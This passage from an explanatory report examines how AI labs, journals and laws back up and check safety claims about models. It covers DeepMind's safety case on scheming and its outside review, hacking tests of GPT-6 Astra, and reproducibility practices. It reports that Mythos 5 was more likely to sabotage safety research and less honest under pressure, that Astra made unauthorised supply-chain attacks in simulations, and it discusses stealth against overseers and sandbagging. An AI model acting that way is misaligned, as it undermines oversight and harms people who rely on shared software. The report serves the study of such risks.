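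Stein-Perlman also argued that labs underestimate their models because they are poor at elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its one test of AI research, then about 0.72 after recalculating to allow several attempts. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta was still right that its model wasn't dangerous, but its tests couldn't support that conclusion. Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked, because the labs disclose too little for a systematic comparison.

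### What later reports fixed

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit working to reduce large-scale risks from technology, reviewed the reports on eight companies' newer models for its winter 2025 safety index. By then, Anthropic was publishing human baselines for Claude Sonnet 4.5's biology tests, along with the scores that would rule a danger in or out. Anthropic still had no formal threshold for hacking.

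OpenAI treated GPT-5, like ChatGPT Agent before it, as High in biology and chemistry. It therefore had to show that its safeguards worked, rather than explain why expert-level scores were harmless, as it had to for o3. Stein-Perlman covered this shift in an August 2025 post titled *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*.

OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell from 41% to 8.5%, a large improvement. But OpenAI rates Astra's hacking ability as Critical, the level above High, so somebody has to explain why 8.5% is low enough for such a model. Part of the explanation must come from safeguards that a refusal rate doesn't measure, such as the stricter limits and wider monitoring that OpenAI applies to higher-risk accounts.

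The original problem remains where labs still claim that a model is below a threshold. OpenAI didn't publish its criteria for High even when METR asked for them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) still recommends that Anthropic replace qualitative thresholds with numbers, and it recommends that OpenAI and DeepMind make their thresholds measurable.

### Simula on the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card

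Labs can also report a result accurately but put it where few people will notice. Simula compared Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the predecessors of the 5.1 models, with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its researchers used only documents, and when they published their summary, Anthropic had already shut both models down worldwide to comply with a US export-control order.

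Anthropic described Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour as "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8" in its launch announcement. But the model's system card also contains results from the UK AI Security Institute, which found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. Simula explains that compromising safety research means working against attempts to test the model's own behaviour. The model had also got worse at resisting prompt injection and handling self-harm. Simula calls this the clearest sign that Anthropic presented the model as better than the evidence shows.

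The headline and the sevenfold increase can both be accurate. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of tests, and sabotage of safety research accounts for 0.05 percentage points of that. A sevenfold increase in sabotage would raise the total only to 2.3%, which most people would call similar to 2%. Simula's summary gives the ratio but not the underlying rates, so it's hard to judge how serious the increase was. Still, a lab that wants to rely on a model for safety research should put this kind of result in its summary.

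Simula could make this criticism only because Anthropic had published the institute's finding. Simula found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and it credits Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI or Google about contamination, meaning test material in the training data. However, Anthropic had stopped giving some details it used to give. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce several of its best benchmark results, because they depended on internal testing software, very large computing budgets or settings unavailable through the public API.

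In the later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic was more open about at least one decline. It wrote in the opening pages that Mythos 5.1 "is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models".

Simula also objected to a safeguard that made the model perform worse on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. This appears to be Anthropic's safeguard against using Fable 5 to develop other frontier language models. Anthropic later revised the card to describe a safeguard that switches to an Opus model instead. A hidden drop in performance is a particular problem for outside testers, who could mistake the lowered score for the model's real limit.

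Switching models openly causes problems too. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Anthropic's coding tool recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log, not in the answer. Through the API, the model refused instead. Evaluators had to decide whether to measure Fable 5 alone or the mixture of answers and refusals that users would get. Anthropic did not release Mythos 5 to the public, so testers needed the company's permission to evaluate it.

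### The Future of Life Institute's grades

For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven experts on AI and its governance to grade nine companies. The experts used public documents and a survey of the companies, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. They considered evidence up to June 3, 2026, before OpenAI released Astra.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
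|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | D- |

Risk assessment is the most relevant of the index's six areas to the evidence behind safety claims. It covers tests for dangerous abilities, elicitation, trials of how much a model helps people, and outside testing. The institute rates OpenAI slightly ahead of the other two leaders because its tests are broader and its outside testers are more varied. It also praises Anthropic's elicitation in tests of scheming and autonomous AI research, an area where Stein-Perlman had criticised the company a year earlier.

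The information-sharing grades are less useful for judging test evidence, because their ten indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence.

The grades are informed opinions. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and a different panel might have given different grades. The institute publishes only the averages, so a C+ could mean that everyone agreed or that one expert gave an A- and another a D. The panel may also be stricter than most. One member, David Krueger, initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk.

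### DeepMind's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its writers break the main claim into smaller claims and support those with evidence, so that a reviewer can see which claim depends on which evidence. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases and update them for as long as a system operates.

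In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. It has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans (acting without its overseers noticing) and basic situational awareness (understanding what it is and the setting it is in).
2. The model lacks at least one of these abilities.

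If both premises are true, the model can't cause severe harm even if it has bad goals. DeepMind therefore didn't have to prove that the model's goals are good, which is harder. It supported the first premise with published arguments and its own threat modelling, and the second with tests on stand-in tasks.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by a team of six, who spent about four person-months looking for weaknesses in the safety case using public documents. DeepMind clarified what it meant by the main claim before the review started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

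They found that the main claim in DeepMind's diagram of the argument was much broader than the text of the paper.

| | Text and evidence | Diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | "almost certainly incapable" (abstract) | "could not" |
| Harm | "severe harm via scheming" | "severe harm" |
| Model | Specific models that DeepMind tested | "AI model X" |
| Setting | A loosely defined internal deployment | "deployment Y" |

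"Almost certainly" allows for a small chance of error that the diagram's "could not" rules out. If DeepMind were 99% sure, the remaining 1% would matter a great deal for harm on this scale, and people who saw only the diagram wouldn't know about it. The diagram and the argument differ even more in the kinds of harm they cover. Read literally, the diagram includes a model that helps a terrorist or makes a disastrous mistake, and DeepMind's argument about scheming doesn't deal with either.

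X and Y are placeholders, which is reasonable in a template that developers fill in for each new model. But the evidence can support the claim only for the models DeepMind tested, and perhaps for close successors. DeepMind limits the case to immediate successors within four months but gives no measurable sign that the case has expired. The setting is also vague, because "internal deployment" could mean use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services such as Search and Android.

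As the reviewers understood it, DeepMind made the claim in the diagram broad on purpose because it assumed that its oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. This makes the argument depend heavily on oversight arrangements that the paper doesn't describe in detail.

### Testing the two premises

DeepMind defended the first premise partly by asserting that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues responded by citing two accidents. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

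DeepMind gave no threshold for severe harm, so the reviewers set their own, which included losses above $1 billion. Only the CrowdStrike outage meets that threshold. The outage is good evidence against DeepMind's general statement about people, but weaker evidence about scheming, because a model scheming to cause an outage would have to deliberately get a harmful change past its overseers. However, it might have to do this only once, which probably takes less skill than deceiving them for months.

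On the second premise, the reviewers asked how much more likely DeepMind's test results would be if the model lacked an ability than if it had it. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the stealth it would need to cause harm in real use. They reached a similar verdict on situational awareness, partly because DeepMind hadn't ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

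The reviewers' standards may be too strict for DeepMind's purpose. They judged the safety case as support for a decision to deploy the model, and they set out to show that the system was unsafe. DeepMind cites the case in the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, but the reviewers couldn't tell whether it had influenced the decision or was only exploratory research. They also praised DeepMind for releasing its tests and for stating its argument more explicitly than most developers do. Without that openness, they couldn't have found the difference between "almost certainly incapable" and "could not".

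### Agreement on Astra's hacking ability

Outside tests can also support a lab's conclusion. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

The UK AI Security Institute built Zero Energy, a simulated company network relevant to the second definition. The network has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

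| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports these figures and the institute's view that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so by the formula for a clean safety test, its true success rate on this network is probably at least 78%. A real company might be harder to break into, because the test network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start.

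The evidence on the first definition is more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers tests on real software and hardware, in which GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the hardest category, Elite. These results are consistent with the rating, since a model can reach Critical by meeting the second definition alone.

It is much easier for outsiders to confirm that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one. A few successful attacks are enough to show that Astra can break into a hardened network. But even if o3 had failed every biology test it was given, it could still have been able to help with a weapon in a way the tests didn't cover.

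The institute's result also supports only the claim about ability, because the institute tested both models with their cyber safeguards off. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that the results don't reflect public use. OpenAI's claim that its safeguards are strong enough for a Critical model needs separate evidence.

The institute's findings on Astra's behaviour fit less well with OpenAI's description. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI credited the model with "respecting task boundaries". In September 2026, the institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. Astra could still be better behaved on average, as OpenAI's comparison with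 GPT-5.6 Sol suggests, but a customer who gives it access to shared code would care more about these attacks than about the average.

### What limited access leaves unknown

Reviewers who see only documents often can't tell whether missing evidence is secret or doesn't exist. Barrett and colleagues expected a full hazard analysis and a description of the system DeepMind was calling safe. They could conclude only that if DeepMind had these, it hadn't published them with the paper. They recommend that developers with confidential evidence disclose that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers.

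Redactions raise similar doubts about evidence that does exist. A lab may remove a passage because it would help an attacker or because it is embarrassing, and readers can't tell which. They know that OpenAI had a passage cut from METR's review of gpt-oss only because METR disclosed the cut.

The findings of testers with access to a model depend on the version and settings the lab provides. The institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13 with the safeguards off, so it couldn't measure how well they work. People who test the public version of Fable 5 see the model and its safeguards together, so they can't tell how capable the model would be if someone got around the safeguards.

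Labs also decide who gets early access. Suppose Heron, the invented model from earlier, has a serious flaw that each outside tester has a 50% chance of finding. If its developer invites five independent testers, there is a 97% chance that at least one will miss the flaw, and the developer could quote only that tester. None of these reviews found a lab doing this, but readers who see one clean report can't rule it out unless the lab names everyone it invited and lets them publish their results.

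## Who requires evidence, and who checks it

Journals and conferences ask for the most evidence and choose a paper's reviewers themselves, but those reviewers seldom rerun an experiment. Labs choose who tests their models and what those testers can see. Large labs now have legal duties in the EU and California, while the developer of a smaller open-weight model can usually publish it without any evidence that it is safe.

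| | Peer-reviewed paper | Model on Hugging Face | Large lab's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the author or developer state? | Claims that match the results, limitations, and a way to reproduce the work | Nothing about safety | A safety framework and a summary of its risk assessments |
| Who checks it? | Reviewers the venue picks | Nobody by default | The lab, testers it invites, and regulators |
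| What can they see? | The paper, plus code if the authors share it | The weights and whatever else the developer uploads | What the lab provides, though EU regulators can demand more |
| When? | Before formal publication, but often after a preprint | After release, if at all | Before release for the lab and its testers, mostly later for regulators |
| What if the claim is wrong? | A correction or, rarely, a retraction | The developer can edit the card | The lab can edit its report, and some false statements can bring fines |

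### The NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS rejects any paper submitted without a completed checklist. The first question on the checklist is whether the main claims in the abstract and introduction "accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope". Under the guidelines, claims should also "reflect how much the results can be expected to generalize to other settings". If the developer of Heron, the invented model from earlier, had tested it on only 500 English prompts, this guideline would be a good reason not to write "Heron refuses harmful requests" in an abstract.

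Authors answer each question on the NeurIPS checklist with yes, no or not applicable and add a sentence or two of justification. Some questions cover limitations, error bars and whether the paper contains what a reader needs to reproduce the main results. A "no" on claims or reproducibility "will not be perceived well", but a "no" isn't generally grounds for rejection. The guidelines allow authors to keep their code private and answer "no because the code is proprietary", but authors must still give other researchers some way to reproduce or verify the work, such as access to a hosted model.

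The checklist is a self-assessment, so an author who overclaims can still answer yes. Reviewers see the answers, but the NeurIPS (2026) handbook doesn't require them to read the supplementary material, where authors submit code. A reviewer can therefore check that the abstract agrees with the results tables without checking that the tables are right. The tables should at least be in the main paper, because NeurIPS calls it inappropriate to put critical experiments that support the main claims in an appendix.

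Good justifications can also make a paper look better than it is. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes an earlier test of an AI tool that compares checklist answers with the paper. When the testers rewrote the justifications but left the paper unchanged, the tool gave more favourable assessments.

At NeurIPS, authors can reply to criticism during review but can't upload a revised paper, and reviewers base their recommendation on the original. NeurIPS expects authors to revise accepted papers in response to the reviews.

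### A journal that lets authors shrink the claim

In the *Acceptance Criteria* of the online journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), the most important question is whether "accurate and convincing evidence" supports a submission's claims. Under TMLR's reviewer guidelines, each reviewer answers yes or no and explains the answer. If the evidence falls short, authors can run more experiments or "adjust (reduce) their claims".

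The second option suits safety research well. The paper on TAR, a safeguard for open-weight models, eventually changed its claim from "thousands" of fine-tuning steps to "hundreds", and the smaller claim was still worth publishing. TMLR also tells reviewers not to reject work for lacking novelty or a state-of-the-art result, so authors risk less by making modest claims.

TMLR's editors can retract a paper whose findings are wrong, even because of an honest mistake, under the journal's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*. If they allow a correction instead, the authors should list significant changes at the end of the paper, and readers can still see the older versions.

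Retractions are very rare. *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) cites a study that found a retraction rate of 0.05% in AI and machine learning. Other researchers often kept citing the retracted papers. Many wrong claims presumably stay in the literature until someone publishes a better test, as Qi and colleagues did for TAR.

### Preprints come first

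NeurIPS lets authors post a preprint under their names before or during review, so the public may read a claim months before reviewers do. The NeurIPS template prints "Preprint. Work in progress." at the bottom of the first page. Authors may not advertise that the paper is under review at NeurIPS, and they risk breaking the anonymity rules if they promote it aggressively.

These rules mainly keep the review fair. They don't stop authors from making a stronger claim in the preprint than reviewers would accept. Anyone who read only the first preprint on TAR would have missed the later correction. A project page has even fewer controls, and authors can leave the old sentence there after changing the paper.

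### Badges for code and data

Some computing conferences have separate committees that examine a paper's artefacts, meaning its code, data and other materials. Many use badges from the ACM, a professional society for computing. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) gives these definitions of the two highest ones:

- "Results Reproduced" means that an independent group got the same result with the authors' own artefacts.
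- "Results Replicated" means that an independent group got the same result with artefacts it developed itself.

ACM swapped the two terms in 2020, so on a badge from before mid-May of that year they have the opposite meanings.

"Results Reproduced" is useful but limited support for a safety claim. If a committee reruns test X and again counts 470 refusals from Heron, it has confirmed only the descriptive claim. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences that had originally been tested with weak attacks. A committee that repeated those original attacks might well have got the same low success rates.

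Committees also have little time. The *Call for Artifacts* for OOPSLA, a programming languages conference, asks authors to write instructions that take no more than a few hours to follow. Submitting an artefact is voluntary, and authors can do so only once their paper is accepted or needs just minor revision. Almost every artefact gets at least one badge. But the committee goes through the paper's claims one by one, and its members may change the inputs to look for limits, which is more than an ordinary reviewer has to do.

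USENIX Security, a leading computer-security conference, is stricter about access. For its 2026 meeting, it made acceptance conditional on authors sharing their artefacts or giving a convincing reason not to. A committee verifies that the promised files are permanently available. Checking that the code works and reproduces the results remains optional and happens after the final papers are due.

USENIX also lets authors put sensitive files, such as working exploits for unpatched software, in a restricted archive and share the rest publicly. They can apply for the "Results Reproduced" badge with files they never publish, because committee members examine them in confidence. Independent reviewers can therefore check secret evidence, although checking tests of a model's knowledge of weapons would require the right expertise and probably a security clearance.

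### What people find when they rerun the work

*Security Conferences*, a web page of artefact statistics, lists 114 artefacts for the 2026 meeting of NDSS, another security conference. Of these, 112 got a badge for availability, 97 for working and 70 (61%) for reproducing the results. The number of artefacts has tripled from 38 in 2024. Authors who expect their code to fail have little reason to apply for a badge, so the 61% may overstate how often results in the field can be reproduced.

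Even a "Results Reproduced" badge doesn't guarantee that other people can use the code. Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026), in *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results Reproduced Badges*, tried 97 artefacts from two security conferences and got 43 of them (44%) to work. About 12% were missing or incomplete. Of the others, 27% needed resources that are hard to obtain and 22% didn't run within an hour. These failures make it much harder for a sceptic to check the original results, but they don't mean the results were wrong.

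Machine learning is further behind because much of its code isn't public. Hicsonmez and colleagues looked at papers from 2021 to 2025 at five leading conferences, including NeurIPS. They found code for 40% to 50% of the papers, depending on the conference. The share fell at all five in 2025.

AI agents could make checking take much less work. At STAI-X, a small 2026 conference, Dong and colleagues had an agent check the code behind 133 tables and figures across all 36 accepted papers before publication. The conference would not publish a paper with unresolved problems. The agent's checks succeeded for only 48 of the 133 results. For 68 of the other 85, the agent judged that the authors didn't need to act, since a check can fail because the data are private or the experiment takes too long to run. Human reviewers approved 20 requests for clarification or repair, covering ten papers, and eventually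 closed all of them, although some results remained unreproduced.

A much larger effort took place after ICML, another major conference, had accepted its 2026 papers. In Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the organisers tasked coding agents with reproducing the major claims of every paper. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days and fully reproduced 266 (12%). They verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers, and agents contradicted or disputed at least one claim in 23%.

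All of these papers had passed peer review, so the 23% looks bad for the field, but it is only a rough guide. An automated judge graded the results, many of the tests were smaller than the originals, and different teams reached conflicting verdicts on 242 papers. Dong and colleagues report that the organisers withdrew one accusation of error because the agent had compared running times in different units. NeurIPS offers a slower, more careful route through its 2026 track for reproduction studies that TMLR has already accepted.

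### What Hugging Face leaves to developers

Hugging Face has rules about what people may upload, but it doesn't require them to test a model for safety or write a model card. A card consists of free text and a block of metadata that the site uses for searches and filters. Hugging Face suggests headings for the text, but the ones on bias, risks and limitations are optional, as Chae and colleagues point out.

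Anyone with an account can normally open a public discussion on a model's page or propose an edit to the card. The model's owner decides whether to accept the edit, and can rewrite the card without approval. The site keeps a history of changes, so readers can find deleted claims such as "safe for schools". But people who downloaded the model before a correction won't learn about it unless they check the page again.

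The licence often leaves users with little recourse. Under the MIT License, which DeepSeek uses for V4, developers provide the work "as is" and disclaim all warranties. A customer who relied on a false statement in the model card would have to try other laws, such as those on deceptive advertising.

Permissive licences make it hard to enforce rules on users too. They cover 61.4% of the 500 popular models that Chae and colleagues studied. The researchers argue that these licences grant rights so broad that they override a separate list of forbidden uses. US courts have also been sceptical of terms that a website links to without making sure users notice them. A developer who writes "we prohibit use for weapons" in a model card may therefore have no practical way to enforce the ban.

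### Labs' own frameworks

Large labs have mostly written their own rules, in documents called safety frameworks. A framework lists the dangerous abilities the lab will test for and the safeguards it will add if a model has them. The lab usually decides what counts as a pass, and it can change the framework later. DeepSeek's new policy on releasing weights is also a self-imposed promise.

Some frameworks give outsiders a role. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that in April 2026 Anthropic committed to publishing risk reports with as few redactions as possible and giving outside reviewers private versions. Anthropic published a technical report and an updated risk assessment for Claude Mythos Preview that month, and two outside organisations published their own evaluations. Key parts of the risk report were redacted, however, and outsiders couldn't reproduce the main safety results. Vishwarupe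 and colleagues chose this example because they consider it the most cooperative disclosure available.

### The EU AI Act

Laws have now made some of these voluntary practices compulsory for the largest developers. The laws mostly identify those developers by training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model.

| Law | Training compute | Revenue limit | In force | Maximum fine |
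|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for "systemic risk" models | Above 10^25 operations | None | August 2, 2025; fines since August 2, 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | Above $500 million a year for the main duties and for fines | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Above 10^26 operations | Above $500 million a year | January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

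In the EU, a model above the threshold counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Article 55 of the AI Act then requires the developer to reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and test the model with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that current safety evidence is too weak for the conclusions people draw from it, so it isn't yet clear which protocols would satisfy Article 55.

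A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers one way to comply. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model around the time of release, explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. In many cases they must also bring in independent evaluators. The public may see only a summary of the report, or nothing.

The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself, so it could see much more than a reader of a system card. It can fine a developer for breaking the rules or for supplying incorrect or misleading information on request. However, its power to fine developers of general-purpose models is only four months old, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The threat of a fine has therefore had little time to change what companies publish.

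### California and New York

SB 53 comes closest to regulating safety claims directly. It bars developers of models above the threshold from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage that risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety framework. They must publish that framework and, when they release a new model, summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and how far outside evaluators took part.

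The rule excuses a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time, so a developer isn't liable just because a better attacker later proves it wrong. It covers only catastrophic risk, which the law defines by harms such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A false claim that a model never gives harmful advice to teenagers could therefore fall outside the rule. Only developers above the revenue limit face the law's fines, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to smaller ones too.

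Only California's attorney general can sue for those fines. The law gives the state no routine right to test a model. Developers can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must describe the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator who suspected that a claim was misleading would at least know that the evidence should exist.

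SB 53 also makes it a violation for a large developer to break its own framework. This gives voluntary promises some legal weight, but it also rewards vagueness, because a breach of a promise to stop at a score of 0.80 is much easier to prove than a breach of a promise to use "holistic" judgement. Labs' lawyers therefore have a reason to resist the Future of Life Institute's calls for measurable thresholds.

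The final version of New York's RAISE Act resembles California's SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while SB 53 allows 15 days in most cases. It also sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and exempts universities doing academic research. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, California's maximum fine equals 0.2% of revenue per violation, while the EU's equals about 3%. The gap is wider for larger companies because only the EU's maximum rises with revenue.

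### Which open-weight developers have legal duties

Releasing a model's weights doesn't exempt its developer from any of these laws once the model is above the threshold, though the EU excuses smaller models under a free and open-source licence from some paperwork. The EU's rules apply wherever a company is based, so a Chinese developer that offers a large enough model there has the same duties as an American one.

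A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each parameter and each token of training text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is almost four times the EU's threshold but well below California's. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24, below both thresholds. The filtered models in the Deep Ignorance study have 6.9 billion parameters and would have needed about 240 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's threshold.

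Meta and Google earn enough revenue to fall under the main duties of California's SB 53, but a company can release a small open model alongside its large closed ones. The law's rule against misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers only models above the threshold, so a misleading statement about the small model could fall outside it. Signing the EU's code is voluntary. The French open-weight developer Mistral signed it, and Meta refused.

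Most people who modify open-weight models have no duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, they generally become responsible for the new version only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals can take a tiny fraction of that.

Compute is also an imperfect stand-in for danger. Developers keep getting more ability from the same amount of training compute, so a model below the threshold today can be more capable than one that was above it two years ago. Outsiders can't always calculate how much compute a model used, because many companies no longer disclose the size of their models or training data.

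### Is academia the strictest?

Academic papers face stricter formal rules on evidence than model releases and lab reports do. NeurIPS tells authors to keep their claims within their evidence, and TMLR can reject a paper whose claims go beyond it. No equivalent rule applies to model cards, and SB 53 covers only misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Academic reviewers are also more independent than testers whom a lab invites, pays or binds with a nondisclosure agreement.

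Some of the most thorough checks have been of lab claims, such as the outside review of DeepMind's safety case and the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests of GPT-6 Astra. Labs get this attention because their models matter more and because governments and nonprofits pay for it. Most papers and nearly all open-weight models get nothing comparable. A conference reviewer has several papers to read and may never open the code.

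So which setting is strictest depends on which stage matters most to the reader. Suppose Heron's developer writes "Heron gives no meaningful help with weapons" in a paper, a model card and a system card, and a year later someone shows that it does. TMLR could retract the paper and leave a notice on it. The developer could delete the sentence from the model card on Hugging Face without announcing the change. If the company were large enough, California's attorney general could sue, but would probably need the unpublished test results to show that the company had no reasonable basis for the claim.

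## Proposals for matching claims to evidence

The developer of Heron, the invented model from earlier, sends it 300 harmful requests. Heron refuses them all, and the developer writes, "Our model is robust to misuse." The test is good evidence that Heron doesn't often fail on such requests. But the true failure rate on them could still be as high as 1%, and nobody tried jailbreaks, long conversations or fine-tuning.

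Researchers have proposed several ways to match safety claims to their evidence. Some proposals would require developers to describe their tests properly or let outsiders check them, and others would require developers to weaken or withdraw claims that their evidence doesn't support. Most of the proposals date from 2025 or 2026, and there is very little data yet on whether they work.

### Listing the claims

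Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS to require a claim inventory from any paper that makes a safety claim about a highly capable general-purpose model. For each claim, authors would name the evidence someone would need to check it, state how much of that evidence they will share, and explain what makes the result uncertain.

The inventory would include a scope statement in which authors say which version of the model they tested, whether they tested it offline or in real use, and which other parts were running, such as filters or human reviewers. They would also have to mention known sources of error, such as grader mistakes or the chance that the model recognised the test. A claim without an adequate scope statement would count as limited in scope, even if the authors had published all their evidence.

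Heron's developer couldn't complete this honestly without changing the original sentence. A version that fits the evidence might read: "We tested Heron 1.0 offline, without the website's filter. It refused all 300 requests in test X, each sent once in English. Its failure rate on similar requests could be up to about 1%. We did not test jailbreaks, long conversations or fine-tuned copies."

This version is longer and much less impressive, but a company could use it to decide whether Heron suits its needs. Authors might respond to such rules with needless hedging, which GPT-6 Astra can also add to papers. The qualifications in Heron's new version are more useful because each one gives readers something specific to test. "Results may not generalise" is too vague for that, and a reviewer could reasonably ask the authors to delete it.

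The rules would apply to models above the compute thresholds in EU or Californian law. They would also apply to any paper that reports a test of whether a model can help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks by itself, copy itself or deceive people strategically. They would apply whatever the result, so authors couldn't avoid them by reporting that a model seemed harmless. The rules would also cover claims used to justify releasing a smaller model for broad use, which would probably include Heron's sentence.

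It's less clear whether the rules would cover a study like *Deep Ignorance*, which tested small research models on harmless stand-in questions. But an inventory might have fixed claims like its tenfold figure, which has no unit.

### Three tiers of disclosure

Authors would assign each claim to one of three tiers.

| Tier | When it applies | What authors share | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
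| Public | Publishing the evidence adds no material risk | Prompts, code, scoring rules, model version and instructions for rerunning the test | An ordinary empirical conclusion |
| Controlled | Publishing would be risky, but confidential review is possible | The evidence with a confidential panel or approved auditors, and a summary with everyone else | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| Restricted | Even confidential review isn't possible | The claim and the reasons for secrecy | Background only, not a release decision |

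If Heron's 300 requests were about ordinary scams and insults, the developer would publish them. If they included detailed questions about nerve agents, the developer would show them to the panel. If it could do neither, it could mention the test but couldn't use the result to argue that Heron was safe to release. A paper whose main result depended on restricted evidence wouldn't be suitable for NeurIPS as an empirical safety paper.

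This link between secrecy and the strength of a claim is the best idea in the proposal. At present, a developer can make the same claim that outside experts found no meaningful help with weapons, whether or not anyone can check it. Under the tiers, the developer could keep the evidence secret but would have to make a weaker claim. That largely answers the objection that test materials may be too hazardous to publish, since authors would never have to publish them.

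The restricted tier would weaken warnings as well as reassurances, because restricted evidence can't support a claim that a model has crossed a danger threshold. If a lab had secret evidence that its model could help someone make a weapon, readers would probably want the lab to say so plainly. It would make more sense to apply the restriction only to reassuring claims.

Authors might also game the tiers, for example by claiming that harmless prompts are too dangerous to publish. Reviewers could challenge the choice of tier, and penalties would range from a request for revision to rejection. But ordinary reviewers would see only the authors' reasons, not the prompts, so false claims would be hard to catch until the confidential panel started work in the second year.

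### The confidential panel

The panel would have five to seven members, mostly staff of government AI safety institutes and academics without ties to the labs. Members who had written a paper with the authors in the past five years would step aside. The panel would examine the evidence on an outside institution's secure computers and publish a statement of 200 to 500 words on whether it supported the claim. The institution would remove the authors' names to keep the review anonymous, although the panel could often guess who they were because so few labs build frontier models.

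A pilot would cover at most five papers per conference. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that each paper would take 40 to 60 hours of the panel's time, or 200 to 300 hours for five papers.

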